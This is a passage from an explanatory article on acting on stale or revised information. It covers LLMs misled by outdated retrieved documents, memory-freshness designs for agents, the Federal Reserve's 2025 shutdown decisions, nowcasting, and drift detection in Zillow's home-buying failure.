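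With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, they abandoned 66% and 75%. The models were arguably doing as they were told then, but such instructions are common. Google, for example, advises having Gemini treat the supplied text as its only trusted source. Better knowledge offered little protection. In a stress test, an outdated document made GPT-5.5 abandon 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

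Putting a date on the document helped little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the guidance was valid in some versions and outdated in others. The models mostly gave the same answer either way. When the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This matches the health-check study, in which models did much better once the harness notified them that the appointment date had passed.

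A system should therefore store the date a record stopped being valid, as well as the date it was written. Guideline writers seldom know when their guideline will be replaced, so someone has to go back and mark the old one, and any program that relies on these dates will be only as good as that upkeep. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking documents partly by date cut the harm by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but that wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list.

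### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), first titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, proposes using fixed rules instead of a model to determine which facts are current. A rule gives the same result every time, needs almost no computation and is easy to inspect afterwards.

Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, uses one such rule. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the program retires the old statement. When the tests required an answer, an ordinary search-based store gave the obsolete value 15% to 40% of the time, and MemStrata did so at most 3% of the time. MemStrata took about 2 seconds per search, while versions that consulted a second model took 16 to 18. The tests favored the rule because the old and new statements were identical except for the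 changed value, and Yadav's company makes MemStrata. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that Reddy and Challaram's comparison changed the prompt, the format and a model setting along with the rule, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

The rule wouldn't catch the leg cast, because "commutes by bike" and "has a cast on one leg" have different relations, so the program would keep both as current. Matching words doesn't help much either. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts between memories. A system needs general knowledge to infer that a cast rules out cycling, and a language model is the most practical source of it.

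Rules that favour the newest statement rely on that statement being right. *MemTxn* (2026), which uses such a rule, acknowledges that the rule orders statements but doesn't establish whether they are true. In a test from *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for an object, with nothing to indicate which was more recent or reliable. A store that keeps only the last report it received would be right half the time. The paper's system kept both, marked the fact as disputed and waited for a later check to settle it, after which it answered 98% of questions correctly. Before an agent commits resources, a "disputed" label is more useful than a confident guess because it shows that the agent needs to check.

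Models also have a poor record of judging which facts are out of date. LightMem used a model to decide which old entries needed updating and missed nearly all of them. In Yadav's tests, versions that asked a model whether two statements conflicted still gave obsolete values in 25% to 60% of cases. The more promising designs use a model for only part of the decision. In CUPMem, a model judges what an event implies, and the labels it assigns then limit what the agent can use. For claims about software, *LatticeMind* (2026) first compares how strong and how recent the evidence is, and consults a model only if that doesn't settle the matter.

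A replacement rule is probably enough for prices, ports and addresses. The model has to be involved in handling facts about people's lives, but when it flags a memory as possibly outdated, it would be better to check the memory than to delete it. A false alarm then requires only one lookup or one question to the user.

### Choosing which memories to recheck

Both approaches work only if the agent receives some information about the change. If a supplier raises a price without announcing it, the store contains no conflict for a rule or a model to detect, and the agent will learn of the increase only by checking. Wu and colleagues' ERRAND system, introduced in the first section, decides which of these checks to spend resources on.

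The agent's ordinary observations keep frequently used memories current without extra actions, which leaves the action budget for rechecking the rest. ERRAND estimates the gain per action from each recheck and performs it only if this exceeds a threshold that rises as the budget runs short. When a memory looks doubtful, ERRAND suspends it but keeps monitoring for evidence that it has become true again.

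With a limit of 12 checking actions per 100 steps, ERRAND succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps. Under the same limit, an agent that rechecked whenever it had a doubt succeeded on 61.9%, and one that chose its checks at random succeeded on 60.8%. An agent that never checked succeeded on 51.1%, and a larger memory without checks made almost no difference (51.2%). When Wu and colleagues removed the limit, ERRAND still spent only 11% of its steps on checks.

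Another agent received perfect information about which memories were stale and simply stopped using them. It succeeded on only 53.8% of steps, well below every agent that spent the same budget on checks. It avoided acting on false information, but it still didn't know which path was open or what the new price was.

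## The Federal Reserve in autumn 2025: deciding on late and missing figures

An agent that knows its data is stale may still have no way to replace it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was in this position in autumn 2025. Much of the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November because Congress had not agreed on funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official figures on jobs and consumer prices, stopped most of its work. The Fed had to make two interest-rate decisions before the figures were up to date again.

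The law requires the Fed to pursue high employment and stable prices. Its main tool is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. A lower rate encourages borrowing and hiring but can push up inflation. The Federal Open Market Committee, which has 12 voting members, normally meets eight times a year to set a target range for the rate.

### What was missing at each meeting

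The September jobs report, due on 3 October, came out on 20 November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*. The bureau cancelled the October report and moved the November report from 5 to 16 December. It also cancelled the October release of the consumer price index (CPI), a major measure of inflation, and moved the November release from 10 to 18 December.

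The bureau made an exception for the September CPI, recalling staff during the shutdown to finish it. Kitco's *US to publish September CPI report this month despite government shutdown* (2025) explains that the Social Security Administration needed the figure to set the following year's benefits by a legal deadline. The bureau published the CPI on 24 October, just in time for the Fed's next meeting.

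| | 28–29 October | 9–10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Latest official jobs figures | August | September |
| Their age on the day of the decision | 11 weeks (normally 7) | 13 weeks (normally 4) |
| Latest CPI | September | September |
| New target range | 3.75–4% | 3.5–3.75% |
| Vote | 10–2 | 9–3 |

The ages in the table are counted from the 12th of the month because both jobs surveys cover the week or pay period that includes that day.

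Both decisions were cuts of a quarter of a percentage point. In October, Stephen Miran wanted a half-point cut and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025) for that meeting record that participants relied on private data, the few government figures still available and reports from businesses. Many agreed that they should be "deliberate" while key data was missing.

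At the press conference afterwards, a reporter asked Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, whether the shutdown might make the Committee more cautious in December. According to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), Powell asked what you do if you are "driving in the fog" and answered, "You slow down." He added that he was not committing to this.

Powell also named substitutes for the missing figures, including online prices from Adobe, wage data from the payroll company ADP and state counts of unemployment claims. He thought these would reveal any large change in the economy but would not give a detailed picture. In the decision rule, s, the chance that a check reveals a change, was high for a sudden recession and low for a 0.1-point rise in unemployment. Such small changes can matter a good deal when choosing between a quarter-point cut and no cut.

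In December the Committee cut rates again. Miran again wanted a half-point cut, while Schmid and Austan Goolsbee wanted none. When a reporter asked why the Fed hadn't waited until January, Powell said that unemployment had risen by three tenths of a point between June and September, that job growth was weak and probably overstated, and that inflation had come in slightly lower (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, 2025).

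### Estimating the present from partial data

Nowcasting means estimating the present value of a quantity whose official figure arrives late. Economists use it most often for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The US Commerce Department normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about four weeks after a quarter ends. In their 2008 paper *Nowcasting*, Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small describe a method that can use about 200 monthly series with different release dates:

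1. Line up the data. A business survey may come out before the month it describes has ended, while trade figures take more than a month. The latest months therefore have gaps, which change with every release.
2. Estimate what the series have in common. Most of them rise and fall together as the economy speeds up and slows down. The model treats each series as x = λf + e, where f is a common factor that changes from month to month, λ is how strongly the series moves with it, and e is whatever is peculiar to that series. The method can use several factors, but one is enough to show the idea.
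3. Estimate the factor for the incomplete months. A procedure called the Kalman filter does this from the series that have arrived and the factor's own recent path. The past relation between the factor and GDP then gives an estimate of current growth.
4. Update the estimate at each release. The model has already predicted the new figure, so only the surprise matters:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (released figure − predicted figure)

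The weight w is larger when the series has been reliable and when the old estimate is uncertain. During a shutdown, the model can still produce estimates from whatever data arrive, but with a wider margin of error.

For example, suppose a nowcast puts growth at 2%, with a standard error (the typical size of its mistake) of 1 percentage point. A new indicator, taken by itself, implies growth of −2%, also with a standard error of 1. If their errors are independent, the weight is

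w = 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5

The new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (−2 − 2) = 0%, and its standard error is √(1² × 1² / (1² + 1²)) = 0.71. If the indicator's standard error were 3 instead of 1, w would be 0.1 and the estimate would fall only to 1.6%.

The formula averages the two estimates and gives a standard error of 0.71 however far apart they are, so the result looks more certain than either estimate alone. In this example they differ by 4 points. If the standard errors of both estimates were right, a gap that wide would occur only about once in 200 cases, so an analyst should suspect that one of the sources is wrong.

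Giannone, Reichlin and Small found that their estimates became more accurate as data arrived during the quarter, and that much of the value of some surveys came from their early release. A rough figure can be more useful than a precise one if only the rough figure is available before the decision.

The Fed's staff made a simple estimate of this kind in October. The Fed's inflation target uses the PCE price index, not the CPI, and the September PCE figure was not yet available. From the CPI, the staff estimated that PCE prices had risen 2.8% over the year, both overall and without food and energy. Both published figures were also 2.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025) for December.

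### When gold imports misled a nowcast

GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, nowcasts GDP by estimating 13 of its components and adding them up. On 28 February 2025, new trade figures helped push its estimate of first-quarter growth from 2.3% to −1.5%. By 3 March the estimate was −2.8%, which would have been a severe contraction.

Much of the fall came from gold. Traders were shipping gold bars to the United States, partly because they feared that new tariffs would cover them. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up spending and subtract imports, because some of the spending went on foreign goods. An imported car cancels out because they add it as a purchase, or as a dealer's stock, and subtract it as an import. The official accounts leave out most gold that investors buy and store. GDPNow's trade data included it, so the model subtracted the gold as an import without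 adding it anywhere else.

The trade figures were up to date and the gold really had arrived, so a freshness check would have found nothing wrong. The relation between the trade deficit and GDP had changed, a temporary case of concept drift. The update rule gave the trade figures a weight based on ordinary years.

Patrick Higgins, the economist who runs GDPNow, identified the problem and, because he knew the shipments were gold, was able to produce a version that adjusted for them. Its final estimate was −1.5%, compared with −2.7% for the standard version. The Commerce Department's first estimate was −0.3%, so the adjustment halved the error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. Some of the remaining error probably came from companies stockpiling other imports ahead of the tariffs, which made it hard to estimate how much had gone into inventories.

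### The late figures, and the old prices inside them

Six days after the December decision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) gave the first official job counts for October and November. Employers had cut 105,000 jobs in October and added 64,000 in November. The October loss came from the federal government, which lost 162,000 jobs as employees who had accepted an offer to resign left the payroll. Private employers added 52,000 that month.

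Unemployment rose from 4.4% in September to 4.6% in November. This is weaker support for the cut than the rounded rates suggest, because rounding exaggerates the change. The underlying counts imply a rise of about 0.12 points, less than the 0.26 points the bureau needed to call a change statistically significant. There will never be an official unemployment rate for October, because nobody surveyed households that month.

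Two days later the bureau reported that consumer prices had risen 2.7% over the year to November. Economists had expected 3.1%, according to the investment blog post *CPI for all items rises 2.7% over 12 months ending in November* (2025). Wiseman and D'Innocenzio warned in *Inflation hits 2.7% in November, still above Fed’s 2% target* (2025) that the shutdown had probably distorted the data. Powell had said much the same before the figure came out.

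The distortion came from old data in the new figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau filled the October gap with the last prices it had collected. Most of these were from September, but rents were from April because the bureau divides its sample of homes into six groups and visits each group every six months.

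The effect on rents lasted longer. Suppose rents rise steadily by 0.25% a month:

- In a normal month, the bureau finds that rents in one group have risen 1.51% in six months. It takes the sixth root of this growth to get the monthly rise, 0.25%.
- In October 2025, it reused the group's April rents, so the recorded rise was zero. The rent index was then 0.25% too low.
- In November, it visited the next group and recorded a normal rise of 0.25%. The index grew at the right rate but remained too low.
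- In April 2026, it returned to the October group and found a rise of 3.04% over twelve months. It took the sixth root as usual and got 0.5%, which made up for the missing month.

Twelve-month rent inflation was therefore too low from October 2025 to March 2026. It will be slightly too high from October 2026 to March 2027, because each month will be compared with a rent index from a year earlier that was too low.

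Shelter makes up more than 40% of the CPI without food and energy (Fortune, 2025), so on these assumptions the frozen rents took about a tenth of a point off that measure. The overall figure was 0.4 points below forecasts. The frozen rents can't explain all of that gap, so either other prices were distorted too or inflation had slowed more than economists thought.

The bureau could have estimated October's rents from their recent trend. Graham reports in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing* that it later tested several alternatives, and all gave higher rent inflation. But the bureau's standard procedure is to fill a gap using similar items observed in the same month, and to reuse an old price only if there are none. A new method would have needed testing and public comment, and the bureau worried that a last-minute change might look like manipulation. President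 Trump had dismissed its commissioner that August after a weak jobs report, which he called rigged.

A fixed rule that people can inspect is valuable in an official statistic, even if the rule is known to be inaccurate when prices are rising. But a central bank doesn't need to take the result at face value. If it knows how the bureau filled the gap, it can adjust its own estimates for the missing month of rent increases.

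### Figures that were wrong from the start

Delay is a different problem from revision, in which statisticians change a figure they have already published. Unlike stale data, which was once correct, a figure that needs revision was inaccurate from the start, and looking it up again on the day of the decision would return the same wrong number. The newest figure is the least stale but usually the least accurate, because many of the underlying reports have not yet arrived.

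A well-known example is US output in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. In January 2009 the Commerce Department estimated that it had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8%. A month later the estimate was 6.2%, and by July 2011 it was 8.9%. More recent estimates are around 8.5%. Congress passed a stimulus of about $787 billion in February 2009, when the latest official figure was still 3.8%, less than half the rate now estimated.

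The jobs figures for 2025 were also revised heavily. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each month and revises its first estimate twice as more replies arrive. Once a year it also adjusts the totals to match unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs but take months to compile. *The Employment Situation* (2026), published in February 2026, lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000 and cut estimated job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The October estimate of job growth, delayed by the shutdown, went from −105,000 to −173,000 in the next report and then to −140,000.

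The Fed had expected something like this. Powell said in December that the official count showed employers adding about 40,000 jobs a month since April, but that it was probably too high by about 60,000 a month, so the true figure might be a loss of 20,000. Like a nowcast, his estimate corrected for a known bias instead of waiting for the tax records.

The February revision supports part of this estimate. Before seasonal adjustment, it removed 862,000 jobs from the count for March 2025, an overcount of about 72,000 a month over the previous year. For May to September, it reduced average job growth from 32,000 to about 13,000 a month, a smaller correction than Powell expected. But its tax records ended in March 2025, so the figures for those later months were still estimates.

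Athanasios Orphanides showed how revisions can mislead people who judge past decisions. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a paper from 2001, he examined a formula that the economist John Taylor had proposed for setting interest rates:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

All quantities are in percent. The output gap is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe that level directly, so the gap is especially prone to revision. If inflation is 3% and the gap appears to be −2%, the formula gives a rate of 4.5%. If economists later decide that the gap was zero, the formula gives 5.5%, which is four quarter-point moves higher.

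Orphanides reconstructed the figures the Fed had when it made its decisions from 1987 to 1992. The interest rates the formula gave with those figures differed considerably from the rates it gave with revised data. A historian who used only the revised data could therefore blame the Fed for departing from a sensible formula when it had followed that formula as well as anyone could at the time. Tests of any agent should likewise score its decision against what it could have known or found out.

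By that standard, the December cut was reasonable but not obviously right. The Committee had seen unemployment rise for several months and had good reason to distrust the job counts. Later data gave mixed evidence, as revisions showed even weaker job growth in 2025, but unemployment fell from a revised 4.5% in November to 4.3% in January.

### How accurate nowcasts are

According to the Atlanta Fed's records, GDPNow's final estimates have missed the first official figure by about 0.8 percentage points on average since 2011. Estimates from early in a quarter are less accurate. The final estimates are typically accurate enough to distinguish a boom from a recession, but not growth of 1.5% from growth of 2%.

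However, the Commerce Department's first estimate of growth has differed from its latest one by more than a percentage point on average. A nowcast can therefore predict the first estimate closely and still be far from later estimates.

The Cleveland Fed's nowcast of CPI inflation for November 2025, for example, was 2.99%, according to the investment blog, about 0.3 points above the official 2.7%. But the official figure included a month of frozen rents, so the nowcast may have been closer to actual inflation than its measured forecast error suggests.

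Language models could help by turning text into indicators. In *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, a 2025 European Central Bank working paper, Gabe de Bondt and Yiqiao Sun had ChatGPT score press releases about business surveys and found that the scores improved nowcasts of euro area growth. Such results call for caution because the model may have learned from its training data how a past quarter turned out. Qian and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as of an earlier date barely helps. A more convincing test would use only press releases published after the model's training data ends.

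### Waiting or acting

The argument for waiting in December was that the missing reports would arrive soon. The jobs report was due in six days and the CPI in eight, and the Committee would also have the December figures by its next meeting, on 27–28 January. According to the minutes, some participants who opposed the cut, or could have supported leaving rates unchanged, thought this data would help them decide. The Committee can hold an unscheduled meeting, but it rarely does so outside emergencies, and doing so could alarm investors, so in practice waiting meant a delay of seven weeks.

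The reports that arrived in December showed higher unemployment and lower inflation, so they would probably not have changed the minds of those who supported a cut. The figures in January might have, because unemployment was falling again by then.

Leaving rates unchanged is also a decision, and its effects depend on what is happening in the economy. If expected inflation falls from 3% to 2.7% while the interest rate stays at 3.9%, the real cost of borrowing rises from 0.9% to 1.2%, slightly more than a quarter-point increase would raise it. Powell's comparison is weak because a central bank that does nothing may tighten or loosen policy without intending to, while a driver who slows down in fog is usually safer. Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's board, objected similarly soon after Powell's remark, saying that fog might be a reason to slow down but was no reason to pull over.

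Economic theory offers some support for Waller. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed that, under certain conditions, a policymaker should act on the best available estimate as if it were certain. The conditions include proportional policy effects and harm that grows with the square of the mistake. Poor data should make the policymaker respond less to each new figure, but a good nowcast already includes that adjustment through the weight w, so slowing down further would count the same uncertainty twice.

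Those conditions leave out how disruptive it would be to change course. In January the Fed could have reversed a quarter-point cut, so the decision was much less of a commitment than deleting a database or building a factory. But a reversal would have confused investors, and several participants worried that cutting rates while inflation was above target would make the Fed seem less committed to its 2% goal. A quarter-point cut was a reasonable compromise because it gave the labour market some help and could have been undone with fairly little disruption.

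Better data might not have produced agreement. Powell said everyone on the Committee thought inflation was too high and the labour market had softened, but that they disagreed about which risk was greater. They all lacked the same reports, yet Miran wanted a larger cut and two others wanted none.

The disagreement continued after the figures arrived. The Committee left rates unchanged in January, but Waller voted for a cut. In a statement anticipating the February revision, he wrote that the figures did "not remotely look like a healthy labor market", according to OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026).

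## Zillow's house-buying algorithm and the detection of a changed market

In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve knew which figures it was missing. A company with up-to-date figures can still lose money if the rule it uses to interpret them no longer works. This appears to be part of why the American property website Zillow bought thousands of homes in 2021 for more than it could expect to resell them for.

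Zillow Offers was an iBuyer, a business that makes quick cash offers for homes online, renovates them and resells them. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the company set its prices using in-person evaluations and algorithms, which estimated the resale price, the time until sale and the costs of renovating, holding and selling the home. The forecast had to reach three to six months ahead. While the business was growing, Zillow aimed to keep its average result, before interest, within 2% of breaking even.

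That target was narrow compared with the error on a single home. The Zestimate, Zillow's public estimate of a home's value, had a median error of 7.26% for homes that were not on the market. The estimates behind its offers were presumably more accurate, since someone had visited the home. But a company that buys thousands of homes can tolerate large individual errors if they are independent, because overpayments and underpayments cancel. A typical error of 11% per home shrinks to about 0.2% in the average of 3,000 homes. An error in the forecast for the whole market doesn't cancel, because it affects every home in the same direction.

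### From a profit to a write-down

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76% on the homes it sold, almost three times the top of its target range. On the *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), held in August, chief executive Rich Barton said prices were moving so quickly it was "hard for us to keep up". Finance chief Allen Parker said the strong market had helped and that this would not last. Both expected the margin to return to the target range later in the year. Meanwhile, Zillow had introduced a new pricing model and was making stronger offers.

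Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032. At that rate of sale, Zillow would have needed more than nine months to sell the homes it bought in those three months. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that the value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021.

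On 17 October, news came out that Zillow had stopped making new offers for the rest of the year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the company blamed a labour shortage. On 2 November it closed the business. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast another $240–265 million of losses, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Barton said Zillow was closing the business because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

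Barton gave a fuller explanation on that day's earnings call. Zillow (2021) told investors that it expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter. He thought Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business needed to be many times larger to make a steady profit, and at that size a similar mistake could endanger the whole company.

The November forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. Write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million, leaving at most about $104 million for the fourth quarter. In its February letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) said it was selling homes faster and on better terms than it had expected.

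### Changed inputs and changed relations

A pricing model takes inputs, x, such as a home's size, location and recent sales nearby, and predicts an outcome, y, the resale price. The chance of seeing a particular combination of the two is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Either factor can change. If Zillow starts buying in a city with larger homes, P(x) changes. The model may still price those homes well if its training data included enough similar ones. If the same kind of home now sells for a different price than it did in the training data, P(y | x) has changed. This second change is called concept drift, though some researchers use the term for both changes.

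In Parker's account, the relation changed during 2021. In the first half of the year, price growth accelerated and Zillow's forecasts failed to keep up. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly. Suppose a company expects prices to rise 1.5% a month over the four months before it resells a home, for a total gain of 6.1%. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the gain is only 2%, so the company has overpaid by about 4% even though prices never fell. This could happen even if every fact the company had about the home was correct on the day of the offer.

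### Three drift detectors

The usual way to find such a change is to record each forecast and compare it with the outcome. The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), for use in monitoring industrial production. It adds up errors that point in the same direction:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, k is an allowance for errors too small to matter, and S starts at zero. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. For a house buyer, the error could be the percentage by which a home sells below its forecast. Seven sales might look like this if the allowance is 1, the threshold is 8, and the market changes after the third sale.

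| Sale | Pricing error | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 11 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the seventh sale, the fourth after the change. No single error reached the threshold, but together they did.

CUSUM requires the user to know the average error under normal conditions and roughly how large a change matters. Setting its false-alarm rate also requires knowing how much errors normally vary, and the standard calculation treats them as independent. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the settings above produce a false alarm about every 340 sales and take about 8 sales to detect a lasting 2-point error. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces false alarms to about one every 930 sales and increases detection time to about 10 sales. The reduction in false alarms is worth the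 slower detection, but real errors on homes vary more and tend to move together within a city, so false alarms would be more common than calculated.

João Gama and colleagues proposed a detector for models that are simply right or wrong in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). A house buyer could use it by counting a forecast as a miss if the home sells for at least 5% less than predicted. The method works as follows:

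1. After each of i sales, calculate the miss rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when p + s reaches the remembered p plus two of the remembered s, and start saving new examples.
4. Declare drift when p + s reaches the remembered p plus three of the remembered s. Then train a new model on the examples saved since the warning.

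The method assumes that misses are independent and that the miss rate stays level or falls as long as the relation holds. Using three standard errors instead of two reduces false alarms but delays detection. A long record also delays detection, because earlier successes keep the overall miss rate low. Suppose 10% of forecasts miss and the rate then jumps to 40%. The method would need about 24 more sales to detect drift after 100 ordinary sales, but about 66 more after 1,000.

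Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by forgetting old results. They described it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries many ways of dividing it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a certain amount, it drops the oldest values and checks again. In the basic version, that amount is

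ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. ADWIN works without being given the normal error rate or the size of change to look for, but it assumes the values are independent. It also needs a lot of data. With δ at 5% and 100 sales in each part, the miss rate would have to rise by 31 percentage points to trigger a cut. With 1,000 in each, 11 points would be enough. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a more sensitive formula that uses the variance of the data.

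### How many homes are bought before the alarm

All three detectors measure delay by the number of outcomes, and a house buyer gets an outcome only when it resells a home. In the CUSUM example, the alarm takes four sales. Suppose that from 1 July a company pays 4% too much for every home, buys 3,227 a month (Zillow's rate in the third quarter) and sells each one four months later. The first overpriced home sells on 1 November, and the alarm follows almost at once. By then the company has bought about 12,900 homes and, at Zillow's average 2021 selling price of $387,600, overpaid by about $200 million.

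A market slowdown shows up sooner, because it also lowers the resale price of homes the company already owns. If monthly price growth falls by one percentage point, the price of a home sold a month later will be about 1% below the forecast, no matter how much of its four-month wait had passed when growth slowed. With sales of about 1,000 a month and no random noise, CUSUM would raise the alarm after about five weeks.

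| What goes wrong | Time to alarm | Homes bought by then |
|---|---|---|
| Price growth slows by one point a month | about 5 weeks | 3,600 |
| Offers are 4% too high, homes sell after 4 months | 4 months | 12,900 |
| Offers are 4% too high, homes sell after 6 months | 6 months | 19,400 |

The first sales may give an overly optimistic picture, because the homes that sell fastest tend to be those buyers find attractive at the asking price. Overpriced homes stay on the market longer, so their pricing errors appear in the data last.

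Purchases also continue after a company detects that the market has changed, because it commits to buying a home when it signs the contract, which can be weeks before it owns the home. At the end of June, Zillow had $1.2 billion of homes under contract. It kept buying in the fourth quarter after announcing the closure, and expected to lose money on many of those homes.

With stakes like these, a company should accept many false alarms. If drift would cost it 4% per home and normal trading earns at most 2%, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of drift is above one in three. Lowering every offer by a few percentage points until more homes have sold is less drastic than pausing and could be worth doing even when drift is less likely.

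### Looking for drift before the outcomes arrive

Some detectors need no outcomes. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftLens, which compares a neural network's internal representations of new inputs with those of earlier ones. DriftLens was more accurate than previous detectors of its kind in most of the paper's tests. It can warn that a model is receiving unfamiliar text or images long before anyone has checked the model's answers.

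But a detector that monitors only inputs can't find a change that doesn't affect them. A three-bedroom house in Phoenix looked the same in September 2021 as it had in May. DriftLens would have been more useful if Zillow had started buying unusual homes, because that would have changed the inputs.

A house buyer can do better by using signs that arrive weeks before a sale closes, such as the offers it receives, how long homes stay listed and how often it has to cut an asking price. Some evidence suggests that these signs would have worked. The data company YipitData says that its analysis correctly indicated that Zillow had mispriced its homes, and that it published its final estimate for the quarter in late October, before Zillow announced its results. YipitData is a vendor advertising a success, and vendors don't tend to advertise their wrong calls. Still, Zillow had at least as much information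 about its own listings as any outsider.

Early signs are also less reliable than sales. A seller may cut an asking price because the first price was too high, and homes usually sell more slowly in autumn. Using early signs in the decision rule shortens the delay but raises f, the chance of a needless block.

### The dispute over the cause

Zillow blamed volatile prices, but its investors give a different explanation. According to the complaint published by their law firm, Kessler Topaz (2026), managers decided that the algorithm was pricing homes too low for Zillow to meet its volume targets, so they overrode it in a programme called Project Ketchup. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises the claim that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, while Midpage's summary of the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow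 Group Inc*, gives a range of 4 to 8 percentage points. The court refused to dismiss most of the suit, but these are still allegations. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will start in September 2027. The suit is about whether Zillow misled its shareholders, so even a verdict may not settle how much each cause contributed.

Between the second quarter and the forecast for the fourth, Zillow's result per home fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. If managers had added 4 to 8 points to every offer, that would explain a third to three quarters of the fall. But Zillow was earning 5.76% when it wanted to be near zero, so raising offers by about that much might have brought it into its target range if prices had kept rising at the same pace. In effect, Zillow had noticed that its model was out of date and corrected it for a boom that was ending. The higher offers and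 the slowing market probably did more damage together than either would have alone.

Evidence from other companies also suggests that the market had changed. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers resold fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. The 1.8% figure includes Zillow's own resales, so Zillow's troubles lowered it somewhat.

A third explanation is that sellers knew more than Zillow did. A homeowner knows about the damp basement and the noisy neighbours, and accepts an offer more readily when it is too high. A buyer whose model is right on average will therefore overpay on average for the homes it gets. Economists call this problem adverse selection. About 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, which left plenty of room for such selection.

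Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*, argue that adverse selection is the main difficulty of the business. Sellers value speed, but a quick offer doesn't reflect anything missing from the algorithm's data. They found that iBuyers therefore concentrated on homes that were easy to value and quick to sell. Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, one of the four economists, was not surprised by Zillow's failure. Adverse selection can explain why margins in this business are thin, but it less easily explains why Zillow's margin fell by more than 10 points in six months. Adverse selection could have worsened as Zillow more than doubled its purchases and raised its bids.

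Renovation delays made matters worse. Zillow's third-quarter revenue from homes was $1.2 billion instead of the $1.45 billion it had expected, mainly because it could not renovate and resell homes fast enough. The investors allege that Zillow caused some of the delays by cutting contractors' pay, which led some contractors to refuse work. Each extra month added holding costs, exposed the home to further price changes, and postponed the sale that would have shown whether the purchase price was right.

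### Opendoor in the same market

Zillow's largest rival, Opendoor, faced the same slowdown. It bought about 15,200 homes in the third quarter of 2021, far more than Zillow, and sold about 6,000. Its gross profit was about 9% of revenue, and it stayed in business. So slower price growth alone didn't have to cause losses on Zillow's scale. Opendoor had been buying homes since 2014 and may have priced them better, reacted sooner or chosen easier ones. The comparison doesn't show which of these explains the difference, but it somewhat supports the investors' claim that Zillow's own decisions mattered.

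Opendoor's success in handling one market change doesn't show that it could handle others. The next change was larger and came when Opendoor owned more homes. Mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, demand for homes fell, and Opendoor wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter and lost $928 million overall.

### What a freshness check could have caught

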